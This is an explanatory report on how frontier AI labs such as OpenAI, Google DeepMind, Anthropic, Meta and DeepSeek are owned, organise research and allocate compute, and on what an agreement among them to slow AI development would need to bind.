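# How frontier AI labs organise their research, and whether they could coordinate if the world required it

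## Where decisions about research are made in a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability so far. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training until the program can write text, produce software or carry out tasks. Few companies can build the most capable models, because doing so takes a lot of compute (the processing power for experiments, training and serving models) and people who know how to use it. Within each company, a fairly small group decides how fast its models improve. Any plan for the labs to slow down together, or to meet common safety standards, would have to influence that group's decisions.

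### The labs and their owners

Five American companies make up most lists of frontier labs in December 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet; xAI; and Meta. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Meta builds its models in-house, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares that carry extra votes. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the internet company Alibaba.

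OpenAI and Anthropic have less usual structures. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company's business. The Foundation holds a minority of the shares, about 26% after the restructuring of October 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives Microsoft roughly 27% at the same date, with current and former employees and investors holding the other 47%. Later funding rounds may have changed those figures.

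Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but the public did not buy control. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US regulator before selling shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary issue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects four of the company's seven directors, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of the company at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,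 but has pared gains since* (2026), but their shares carry no votes. They have other kinds of influence because they sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

### From experiment to release

Researchers first test an idea, such as a new way of mixing training data, on a model far smaller than the one they eventually want, and check whether the gain holds as they increase the size. Many ideas fail at this point, before they have used much compute. Those that work go into pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. A pretraining run at the frontier can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may follow a question with more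 questions instead of an answer.

Post-training turns this raw model into a usable assistant, or into an agent that works through a long task with software tools. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens the higher-scoring behaviour. The tasks need a setting, such as a simulated office computer or a code base with a bug in it, and building these "environments" has become a separate job. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers of them, and for another that makes long, realistic environments for training agents.

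Staff test the model during and after training. They measure how useful it is and whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The lab then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Employees usually use a new model before customers do, and the lab often releases it in stages, starting with selected customers.

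Internal use is easy to overlook because customers don't see it, but it feeds back into the earlier stages. Mint cites Anthropic's prospectus, which says that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026 and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic published these numbers while selling shares. Even if the figures greatly overstate the effect, a better model may speed up work on its successor from the day researchers receive it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan.

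### The decisions that set the pace

Five decisions along this path most affect how fast a lab moves. The labs publish little about who approves each one, so the middle column below shows the usual pattern rather than any company's written rule.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| What to research | Researchers and team leads for small experiments; heads of research for large programmes | Determines which improvements are ready for the next model |
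| Who gets compute | Research leaders divide it among teams; the chief executive and board approve the contracts that set the total | Limits how many ideas a team can test, and at what size |
| When a large run starts | Head of research with the chief executive | Commits a large block of chips for weeks or months |
| When staff may use a new model | Research, security and safety leaders | Can speed up work on the successor |
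| When to release it | Chief executive, with advice from product, safety and legal staff; a board committee may be able to object | Brings in revenue and puts pressure on rivals |

Compute is the easiest of the five to trace because it costs so much. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated from the prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. A year earlier, the research share was about half. Anthropic says that it runs its chips as one pool across all workloads and that customers want more than it can supply, so a chip used for research could often be earning money instead. The company does not disclose how it decides between the two uses.

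Labs decide the size of the computing pool further in advance. Anthropic has bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Mint put the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Executives who sign such contracts limit the choices of whoever has to decide two years later whether to postpone a run.

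Early in 2025 a venture capitalist argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that technical staff hold more power than their place in the hierarchy suggests, because a lab cannot easily replace them. One technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The best evidence for the argument comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But the writer concedes that leaders control the budgets and that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. Researchers therefore have a good deal of say over what a lab tries, and together they can pressure its leaders into reversing a decision, but they still don't decide whether to start a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

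Boards are involved mostly at the end of the process, in decisions about release. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee for these decisions. Its head, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the non-profit's board but not on the company's, under an agreement with California's attorney general that Transformer described in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This keeps one person at some distance from the commercial side, but gives the committee no obvious part in earlier decisions about research and compute.

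### Who works there

The people who make or shape these decisions work in companies that increasingly hire for jobs outside research. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, becoming the largest category at both. Research accounted for 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The fastest growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

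Some of the engineering vacancies suggest differences in strategy. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, or 3% of its list, while Anthropic had none and was instead looking for people to oversee data centres built by outside partners. The 3% figure implies that OpenAI had around 700 openings in all, and so only about fifty in research. xAI had 27 openings in "human data", the work of labelling and writing examples from which models learn. Other labs tend to outsource this work or recruit for it less visibly.

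These figures are counts of advertised vacancies, not of staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 adverts may be large and growing or may not exist yet. One listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none. The adverts probably understate research hiring, since labs court well-known researchers directly and have no need to advertise for them. DeepMind's adverts are also misleading about sales, because they include hardly any sales jobs when Google's existing sales force already distributes its Gemini models. The text of the study gives no share for safety or product staff, so we cannot tell from it whether safety teams have kept up with sales teams.

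The general direction still looks right. *The Evolving AI Workforce*, a preprint by Westover and Tang on 19 AI companies from 2023 to 2025, found a similar shift towards sales, operations and strategy. A company with more people who need new products to sell will presumably have more people arguing for release, although neither study looked at whose arguments prevail.

### How outsiders know

A stock-market filing is the best source on a lab's money and formal control, because US law makes a company liable for misleading investors in it. Its main limitation is what it leaves out. Anthropic's first public version left third-quarter revenue and total commitments blank. Lawyers write the warnings in these filings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and Mint counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages in Anthropic's, so a warning is weak evidence of how seriously executives take the danger.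 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down. There is also little to compare the filing with, because Anthropic was the first stand-alone frontier lab to list, OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, and DeepMind's finances are included in Alphabet's.

Company posts deserve trust on claims that a reader can check. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI explains that the Foundation controls the business, which is a matter of legal record. It also claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", which is advertising. Posts about research methods fall between the two, because their writers know the subject but chose which projects to describe.

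Interviews supply what posts leave out, such as how a team argued over a run and who gave way. But serving employees usually speak with their employer's permission. Private conversations are even less useful to the reader, because nobody outside them can check what was said. The Brookings writer, for example, reports that lab executives privately agree about the power of their staff. Former staff can speak more freely, within any confidentiality terms they signed, and are sometimes the only witnesses to a disputed decision. But some have a grievance, shares in the company or a job with a competitor. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly as labs grow. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts Anthropic's staff at 300 in 2023, when Pasricha counted them for an organisation chart for the news site The Information. By the end of September 2026 there were about 5,300, roughly eighteen times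 as many.

In October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus confirmed leaked details of its finances and listing plans that Reuters had already published, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's report that the company was aiming to list in the week of 16 November also proved right. Both reports concerned facts that a document or a date could later confirm. A leaked account of why a lab delayed a model can rarely be checked this way, and it is credible mainly when people with opposed interests give the same account.

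### What an agreement would have to bind

On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is well placed to keep this promise because he runs the company and he and his co-founders hold most of the general votes.

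An agreement among rivals can fail in more ways. If several labs agreed only to delay their releases, each could keep training, give the finished model to its own researchers, and end the delay with a stronger successor than it would otherwise have had. A limit on large pretraining runs would prevent part of this, but it would not restrict post-training or internal use. The commitment also has to come from whoever makes the decisions. A commitment from DeepMind means little unless Alphabet backs it, and one from xAI needs SpaceX's backing. An agreement between labs can slow AI development only if it binds their decisions about research, compute, training runs, internal use and release, or enough of these that a lab cannot make up the lost progress through the others.

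## Choosing how to organise researchers

A lab can more easily keep a promise to slow down if one executive approves every large training run than if a few engineers can start a project without asking anyone. Labs differ in this, and they also reorganise. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta all changed who directs their research.

There is no agreed way to classify AI labs. The five types below are one reading of company memos, interviews and press reports: small teams that set their own direction, a central bet that research leaders choose, a merged corporate lab with one flagship model, a long-term institute alongside the model group, and a flat company whose founder closely manages research. The types describe ways of working more than whole companies, and OpenAI is the example for two of them.

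### Small teams that set their own direction

Soon after the engineer Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, he asked for the next quarter's roadmap and learned there wasn't one. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), written three weeks after he left, he said that a few people would instead build something without asking permission, and others would join if it looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

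Managers in such a lab have to persuade researchers more than assign them. French-Owen writes that most research began when someone drew a researcher into an interesting problem. The best managers saw how to combine separate efforts into one bigger training run, which was how results reached the main model.

The main advantage is speed. About eight engineers, four researchers and five other staff took Codex from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. When they asked for experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two arrived the next day. But existing teams helped with infrastructure, reinforcement learning and human data, and Codex was a product built around a model, so the episode is better evidence about shipping software than about inventing a training method.

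One drawback was duplicated code. French-Owen saw perhaps half a dozen libraries that did the same job, because each team had written its own. Another was that people tended to ignore problems they thought were boring or already solved. Much safety testing is repetitive work that self-directed researchers might also avoid, though French-Owen doesn't make this connection.

French-Owen also doesn't say who divided the chips. He says their cost made nearly everything else a rounding error, and that one niche Codex feature cost as much in chips as the entire infrastructure of Segment, his previous company. Presumably people could start projects freely only until they needed a large block of compute, which somebody had to grant. He worked mostly on a product, and he calls his view a "little window" into a company that grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his first year. OpenAI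 did have a quarterly roadmap by the time he wrote, so some of what he describes was already ending.

### A central bet

A year later, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described a more orderly system in an interview published as *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). The company has one organisation for pretraining, one for reinforcement learning and one for alignment and post-training. (Alignment means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend.) Each organisation ties perhaps three to five bets into the main research roadmap. Leaders give those bets large blocks of compute and leave managers a flexible pool for ideas the managers believe in.

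The roadmap is supposed to stay stable, while the order of work and the division of resources change. Chen uses each round of compute allocation to ask whether chips and people are still in the right places. His interviewer had heard that OpenAI went through some 300 projects every one to two months, which Chen neither confirmed nor corrected.

His main example is reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first public reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Pretraining followed by post-training already seemed to work well, so people at the company asked why they should spend effort on anything else. Chen credits Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, with the conviction to push on. Even then, getting the whole company behind the idea took a lot of steering.

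Self-directed teams would have struggled to do this alone. An early experiment can require few chips, but showing that a new kind of training keeps improving with scale requires many that other people want. Only research leaders can reassign those chips before the idea has been shown to work. They also persuade colleagues more easily if, as Chen says of OpenAI, the managers are often the people who previously did the best research.

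Leaders might choose the wrong approach and deprive the alternative of resources. Chen's example is a bet that paid off, and because executives like to talk about those, it can't show how often such bets fail. A wrong choice could go unnoticed for months, until a competitor released something better, because everyone's internal measures would be tracking progress on the chosen path. OpenAI's protection is that researchers can still bring evidence against the plan. Chen says that several core parts of the roadmap began with someone working without direction.

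His account and French-Owen's are reasonably consistent if self-directed work continued under a more directed programme. Chen says that OpenAI is focusing its bets and directing compute a little more than before. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names an automated researcher as the company's "bigger bet". Any future agreement to slow down would have to cover that project too.

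### One merged lab for one flagship model

In April 2023 Google merged two AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed its managers. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2023) told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. A new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep learning team, would oversee research progress and direction. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the merged lab its first joint project, according to The Next Web. The project was to build a series of models that handle several kinds of data, and these became Gemini.

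Google then gave DeepMind more of the work of turning research into products. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining model-building teams in Google Research would join DeepMind. This would put compute-intensive work in one place and give Google's product divisions a single point of access to the models. The Gemini app team followed in October. In a memo quoted in TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization*, Pichai promised that the move would improve feedback and make post-training more efficient. *How Google is changing to compete with ChatGPT* (2024) points out that Hassabis had not previously controlled the people who brought his researchers' models to the public.

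On paper, research findings now had a short path into products, because the researchers, the people who trained Gemini and the people who ran the app all reported to one man. Gemini also did well for a while. Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in November 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response.

Google lost the lead quickly. It unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but still hadn't released it in August. Engineers who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* blamed a failure to prioritise coding. One traced this to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. The engineer said that by the time a company notices such a mistake, months have passed, and then the matter becomes political.

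Cai of Reuters spoke to seven people who knew the Gemini effort for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Two said that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left less capacity for coding. Four blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases. *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, by Love, Ghaffary and colleagues, reports that the merger had also left researchers on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both.

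Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, some may have talked to more than one reporter, and people who feel their side is losing tend to criticise management. But there is other evidence that Google lagged. In August, the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's strongest released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, and a Google spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company had to improve at coding and agents. The cause is less certain. The merged lab had produced Gemini 3 months earlier, so the merger is unlikely to explain the decline by itself. A better guess is that Google put everyone into one organisation without settling who would decide when the project leaders disagreed.

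Google's next move fits that guess. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chair of the lab and Kavukcuoglu took over its daily running, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis's message to staff. Kavukcuoglu became responsible for Gemini, frontier research, the app and the developer teams, and a spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions. He had already overseen model development for more than a year, so the change partly formalised his existing role. Google did not attribute the change to model delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something underperforms, Google generally carries out a huge reorganisation and reallocates compute.

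Kavukcuoglu still doesn't control the compute. Cai reports that Google's scarce AI chips also serve its cloud customers and its own products, and that managers in the cloud division hoped his appointment would calm their disputes with DeepMind over who gets the chips. Merging labs can end rivalry between research groups but leave a harder dispute with the rest of the company over compute.

The lab also lost people to the strain. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and watching colleagues burn out. In one week in June, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. In August the other two technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left too, which made Kavukcuoglu the only Gemini co-lead still at Google, according to Love and colleagues. Staff also said they could expect large financial gains from joining a company about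 to list its shares, which no internal reform at Google could match.

Google eventually shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News reported in October, and announced Gemini 4 on 30 September. It's too early to credit the new chain of command with Gemini 4, because Google said before the August changes that it had begun training the model.

### A research institute beside the model group

Companies can instead put long-term research in an institute separate from the group building the next product. The institute's scientists choose questions that may take years to answer, and the product group uses whatever results it finds useful. Meta ran its laboratory FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) roughly this way for about a decade, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as its best-known figure.

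The arrangement was in trouble before Meta changed it. When FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced her departure in April 2025, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some insiders said the lab was fading, while Meta described a new beginning.

That summer, Meta put its AI staff into an organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs, under its new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and soon divided it into four teams. TBD Lab, a small group led by Wang, trains the largest models. FAIR remained a long-term research lab, under Rob Fergus with LeCun as chief scientist, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. The other two teams handled products and infrastructure. Wang said the split was meant to speed up the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Outlook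 Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. Most of Meta's senior AI leaders now reported to Wang, according to The American Bazaar.

A discovery at FAIR therefore reached the main model only if another team adopted it. Wang wrote in a memo, which Business Insider published, that he expected TBD Lab to take FAIR's ideas into its larger runs. But people building a model to a deadline have little reason to adopt an outsider's idea unless it helps immediately, and the institute can't force them to.

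Meta soon showed that it valued its model group more than FAIR. Roth reported in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division* that in October 2025 the company planned to cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, while TBD Lab kept hiring. LeCun left late that year to start his own company, according to the Longterm Wiki. FAIR had lost its head and its chief scientist within a year, and it entered 2026 much weaker than the model group.

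By the following August, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's models above Google's, so the cuts did no visible harm to Meta's competitive position. But that is a poor test of the decision, because an institute exists to do research whose value appears years later. Outsiders can see people leaving and budgets shrinking, but a company that gives up such research may never learn what it missed.

Google kept its own research institute, Google Research, when it concentrated model building in DeepMind. Google Research still covers computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science, but it lost the teams that train large models, and with them much of its claim on compute. Three people told Cai that some DeepMind staff under the leaders who left in August 2026 had been unusually free to do research with no direct link to Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen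 to the staff's projects. At both companies, long-term work seems to have depended on a senior scientist who could protect it.

### A founder who runs research closely

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a flat company under its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from him. He told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that staff could use the chips in the training cluster without approval and recruit any interested colleague, and that management put more resources behind ideas that showed promise. He gave the example of a young researcher who had thought of a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. DeepSeek built a team around the idea, spent months making it work and put it in its main model.

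This resembles French-Owen's OpenAI, but with fewer layers between the researcher with an idea and the person who can fund it. A founder who understands the work can back an unusual idea within an afternoon. But he can also be wrong with nobody able to stop him, and he has the same limited attention as the company grows. Liang was describing his own firm, before it became famous in early 2025, and we can't tell from the interview whether the open cluster survived. Elon Musk's xAI probably belongs here too. Musk divided it into four teams in February 2026, after several co-founders had left, but we can infer little from that about who chooses the experiments.

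Google is far from flat, but it offers a better-documented example of a founder's influence. Sergey Brin no longer holds an executive title, but at a meeting with hundreds of employees in April 2026 he urged DeepMind to move faster. One of Cai's sources says that he used his standing as co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement. Brin described the division of labour in June: he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the teams, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver.

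Staff seemed to like having Brin there. One engineer said Brin was hands-on, whereas he had never seen Hassabis walking around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based. However, a binding commitment from DeepMind's official head to slow some work would be worth less if a founder with no title could still move chips towards that work.

### Where safety researchers sit

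Every lab also has to decide whether to put its safety researchers in their own department. OpenAI tried this in July 2023 with the Superalignment team, which Sutskever set up to work on controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI’s research*, which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the team disbanded soon after Sutskever quit in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with him, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

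A separate team can choose questions that aren't yet relevant to any product. Superalignment had that freedom, but the executives who allocated its compute also allocated everyone else's, and a promised share is only useful if somebody senior insists on it. The team didn't last after its sponsor left.

French-Owen joined OpenAI the month it dissolved the team. He found more people working on safety than the company's critics might expect, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on the risk of an AI system seeking power for itself. This is only one person's account, and OpenAI's emphasis may have been similar before. Still, it is what one would expect after a company dissolves its group for long-term risks and leaves its other safety staff working close to its products.

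OpenAI disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Despite its name, the group mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it ended less technical research than disbanding Superalignment had.

Chen describes alignment and post-training as parts of one organisation at OpenAI. One practical advantage is that a researcher who finds a fault in a model's behaviour can directly help to change the post-training that shapes it. The arrangement also makes the same managers responsible for the model's safety and its usefulness. If those aims conflict shortly before a launch, the managers can settle the matter among themselves without telling the board or the public that there was a disagreement.

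In 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind, to be nearer the people who build the models, and put other teams into a central Trust and Safety group that does more of the testing. Chen makes a good argument that people should not write ordinary performance tests that their own model has to pass, because they would have a reason to make the tests easy. The argument applies at least as strongly to tests for dangerous abilities, where a bad result can delay a release.

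Working closely with the models doesn't give safety researchers influence over what the company does with them. Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team and resigned in June 2026 over a contract that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that he had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to win over Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Safety researchers will have a say in such decisions, or in whether to start a large training run, only if the company explicitly gives them one.

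### Comparing the five

At OpenAI, Google and Meta, fewer people seem to direct the main model than two or three years ago, so fewer people would have to agree to a slowdown. Pichai and Kavukcuoglu could probably postpone a Gemini run within a day. But the companies concentrated this authority in fewer executives because they wanted to move faster. Small experiments would be harder to limit than big runs under any of the five arrangements, especially where staff can start work without permission.

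In the table, † marks an entry that rests on one person's account.

| Type and case | Who picks the questions | Who holds the compute | How a result reaches the main model | What it does well | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed teams (OpenAI, 2024–25) | Researchers and small teams† | Undocumented | Managers combine promising experiments in a larger run† | Starts quickly and tries many ideas† | Duplicate work; dull problems left alone† |
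| Central bet (OpenAI's reasoning models) | Research leaders, with some ideas from below† | Leaders assign large blocks; managers have flexible pools† | The bet is part of the main roadmap† | Funds a costly idea before it has paid off† | Probably late, when a rival succeeds with a neglected idea |
| Merged lab (Google DeepMind) | Head of the lab, under pressure from the parent company | Parent company, which also supplies its cloud and products | The lab trains the flagship model itself | Gathers people and chips behind one model | Late releases, disputes over priorities, departures |
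| Separate institute (Meta's FAIR) | The institute's scientists | Undocumented | The model group chooses whether to adopt it | Pursues questions that take years | Job cuts and departures |
| Founder-run company (DeepSeek, 2024) | Staff, with the founder backing the best ideas† | Open to staff; management adds more for promising work† | A team forms around the idea and builds it into the model† | Few layers between an idea and the money for it† | Undocumented |

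## Running a model-training project

Any lab has good reason to test its researchers' ideas on small models first. A failed small experiment wastes a day on a few chips, while a failed pretraining run can waste months and hundreds of millions of dollars.

### From a small experiment to the main run

Suppose a researcher thinks that more computer code in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. She trains two small models that differ only in how much code they read, and compares their scores. She should keep the models small to save money, but if neither can solve any of the test problems, their scores won't show whether the extra code helped. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who trained openly published models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), recommends experimenting on the smallest model that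 gives a reliable signal.

If the extra code helps, she repeats the comparison on larger models. A model's prediction error tends to fall along a smooth curve as its developers use more compute, and researchers call the formula for that curve a scaling law. The simplest version is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the error and C is the compute. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from small runs, and can then predict the error of a run much larger than any they have tried.

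An idea that lowers a reduces the error by the same proportion at every size, but one that changes b, the rate at which error falls, can help in a small experiment and hurt in a large one. Suppose an old recipe has an error of C^(−0.05) and a new one has an error of 0.97 × C^(−0.045), where C = 1 is the first experiment. The new recipe starts with 3% less error. The two have equal error at about 440 times the compute, and at 10,000 times the new recipe has 1.6% more, so a researcher who adopted it after only the first experiment would make a main model of that size worse.

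Gains can disappear for other reasons too. A change may teach a small model something that a larger model would have learned anyway. Two changes that each help alone may correct the same weakness, so together they add little more than either one. Settings may also need to change with model size. Lambert writes that bigger models usually need a lower learning rate, which means that training should adjust the parameters by less at each step. Some faults, such as instability after weeks of steady progress, may appear only at full size.

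Small tests can also make a lab reject a good idea. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, saves proportionally more compute as training runs grow, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lab that tested it only at the smallest size would have underrated it.

An idea that passes these tests still has to work in combination with other researchers' ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers write evaluations to judge the change, build software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Epoch AI suggests that the labs with the largest runs may prefer familiar methods, because a new method that fails costs them many times more.

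### Dividing compute between experiments and large runs

All this testing seems to cost more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, training data generated by other models, and unreleased models.

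These estimates are rough. Denain and Wu had to assume what the chips cost and how heavily they were used, and about 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. The shares are also of spending rather than computation. Chips spend more time idle during experiments, as staff fix failed jobs or wait between runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

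A lab has to spend some of its compute on large runs, because only they show how its ideas work together at full scale. But the size of the final run is a poor measure of how much research the lab is doing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rule that limited only final runs would not restrict most of this spending.

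Labs can also move compute easily from one model to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the chips. This is one company's account of one week, and the replacement work may have been less valuable. Still, it suggests that pausing work on one model could slow a lab's research by much less than that model's share of the chips.

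In a rare disclosure, Anthropic said that safety research used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers the estimate conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

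### What many people can do at once

A lab with thousands of employees can speed up some parts of a training project by adding people. Lambert thinks this is easy for collecting data and creating evaluations, but that it seems impossible for the final decisions about data and architecture (the model's internal design).

A hundred people can build datasets independently, but the model will have one architecture and one training mix, and each choice affects the others. More code in the mix leaves less room for other data, and a new architecture may change which mix works best. Somebody has to compare all the evidence and choose. Lambert therefore advises companies to keep the core modelling team small as they grow, preferably in one room, and to separate only the work that doesn't need joint design. For example, a group that adjusts the model's character can work at some distance from one that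 develops training algorithms. Google's Gemini researchers, by contrast, were split between California and London.

Pretraining and post-training also need different planning. A lab does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so an improvement has to be ready when one starts. If it is a month late, the team must either delay using an expensive block of chips or leave the improvement for the next run. Post-training is cheaper and largely continuous. A team can take the same pretrained model, add a better set of tasks, and train another version within days or weeks.

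In a slowdown, executives could hold off on starting a pretraining run, but post-training has no clear point at which to wait, so stopping it would mean interrupting work that many people do every day.

### Tülu 3, a small project in detail

Frontier labs closely guard how they run their training projects, but Lambert has described a smaller, open project he worked on, Tülu 3. It was the main work of Ai2's post-training team from mid-July to 21 November 2024. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, most of them researchers rather than engineers. The team started from Llama 3.1, a family of models Meta had already pretrained, and tried to make them better assistants.

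They did most of their experiments on the smallest version. The chips in the table are Nvidia H100s, then a standard graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI training. The times are for fairly light training on about a million examples.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of experiments | GPUs per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | About 80% | Usually 8 or 32 | Less than a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | Usually 32 or 64 | 2 to 3 days |
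| 405 billion | A handful of runs | 256 | Several days |

The large runs made up a much larger share of the compute than of the number of runs. A run that occupies 256 GPUs for two days uses 12,288 GPU-hours, at least 64 times as many as an 8-GPU run that finishes within a day.

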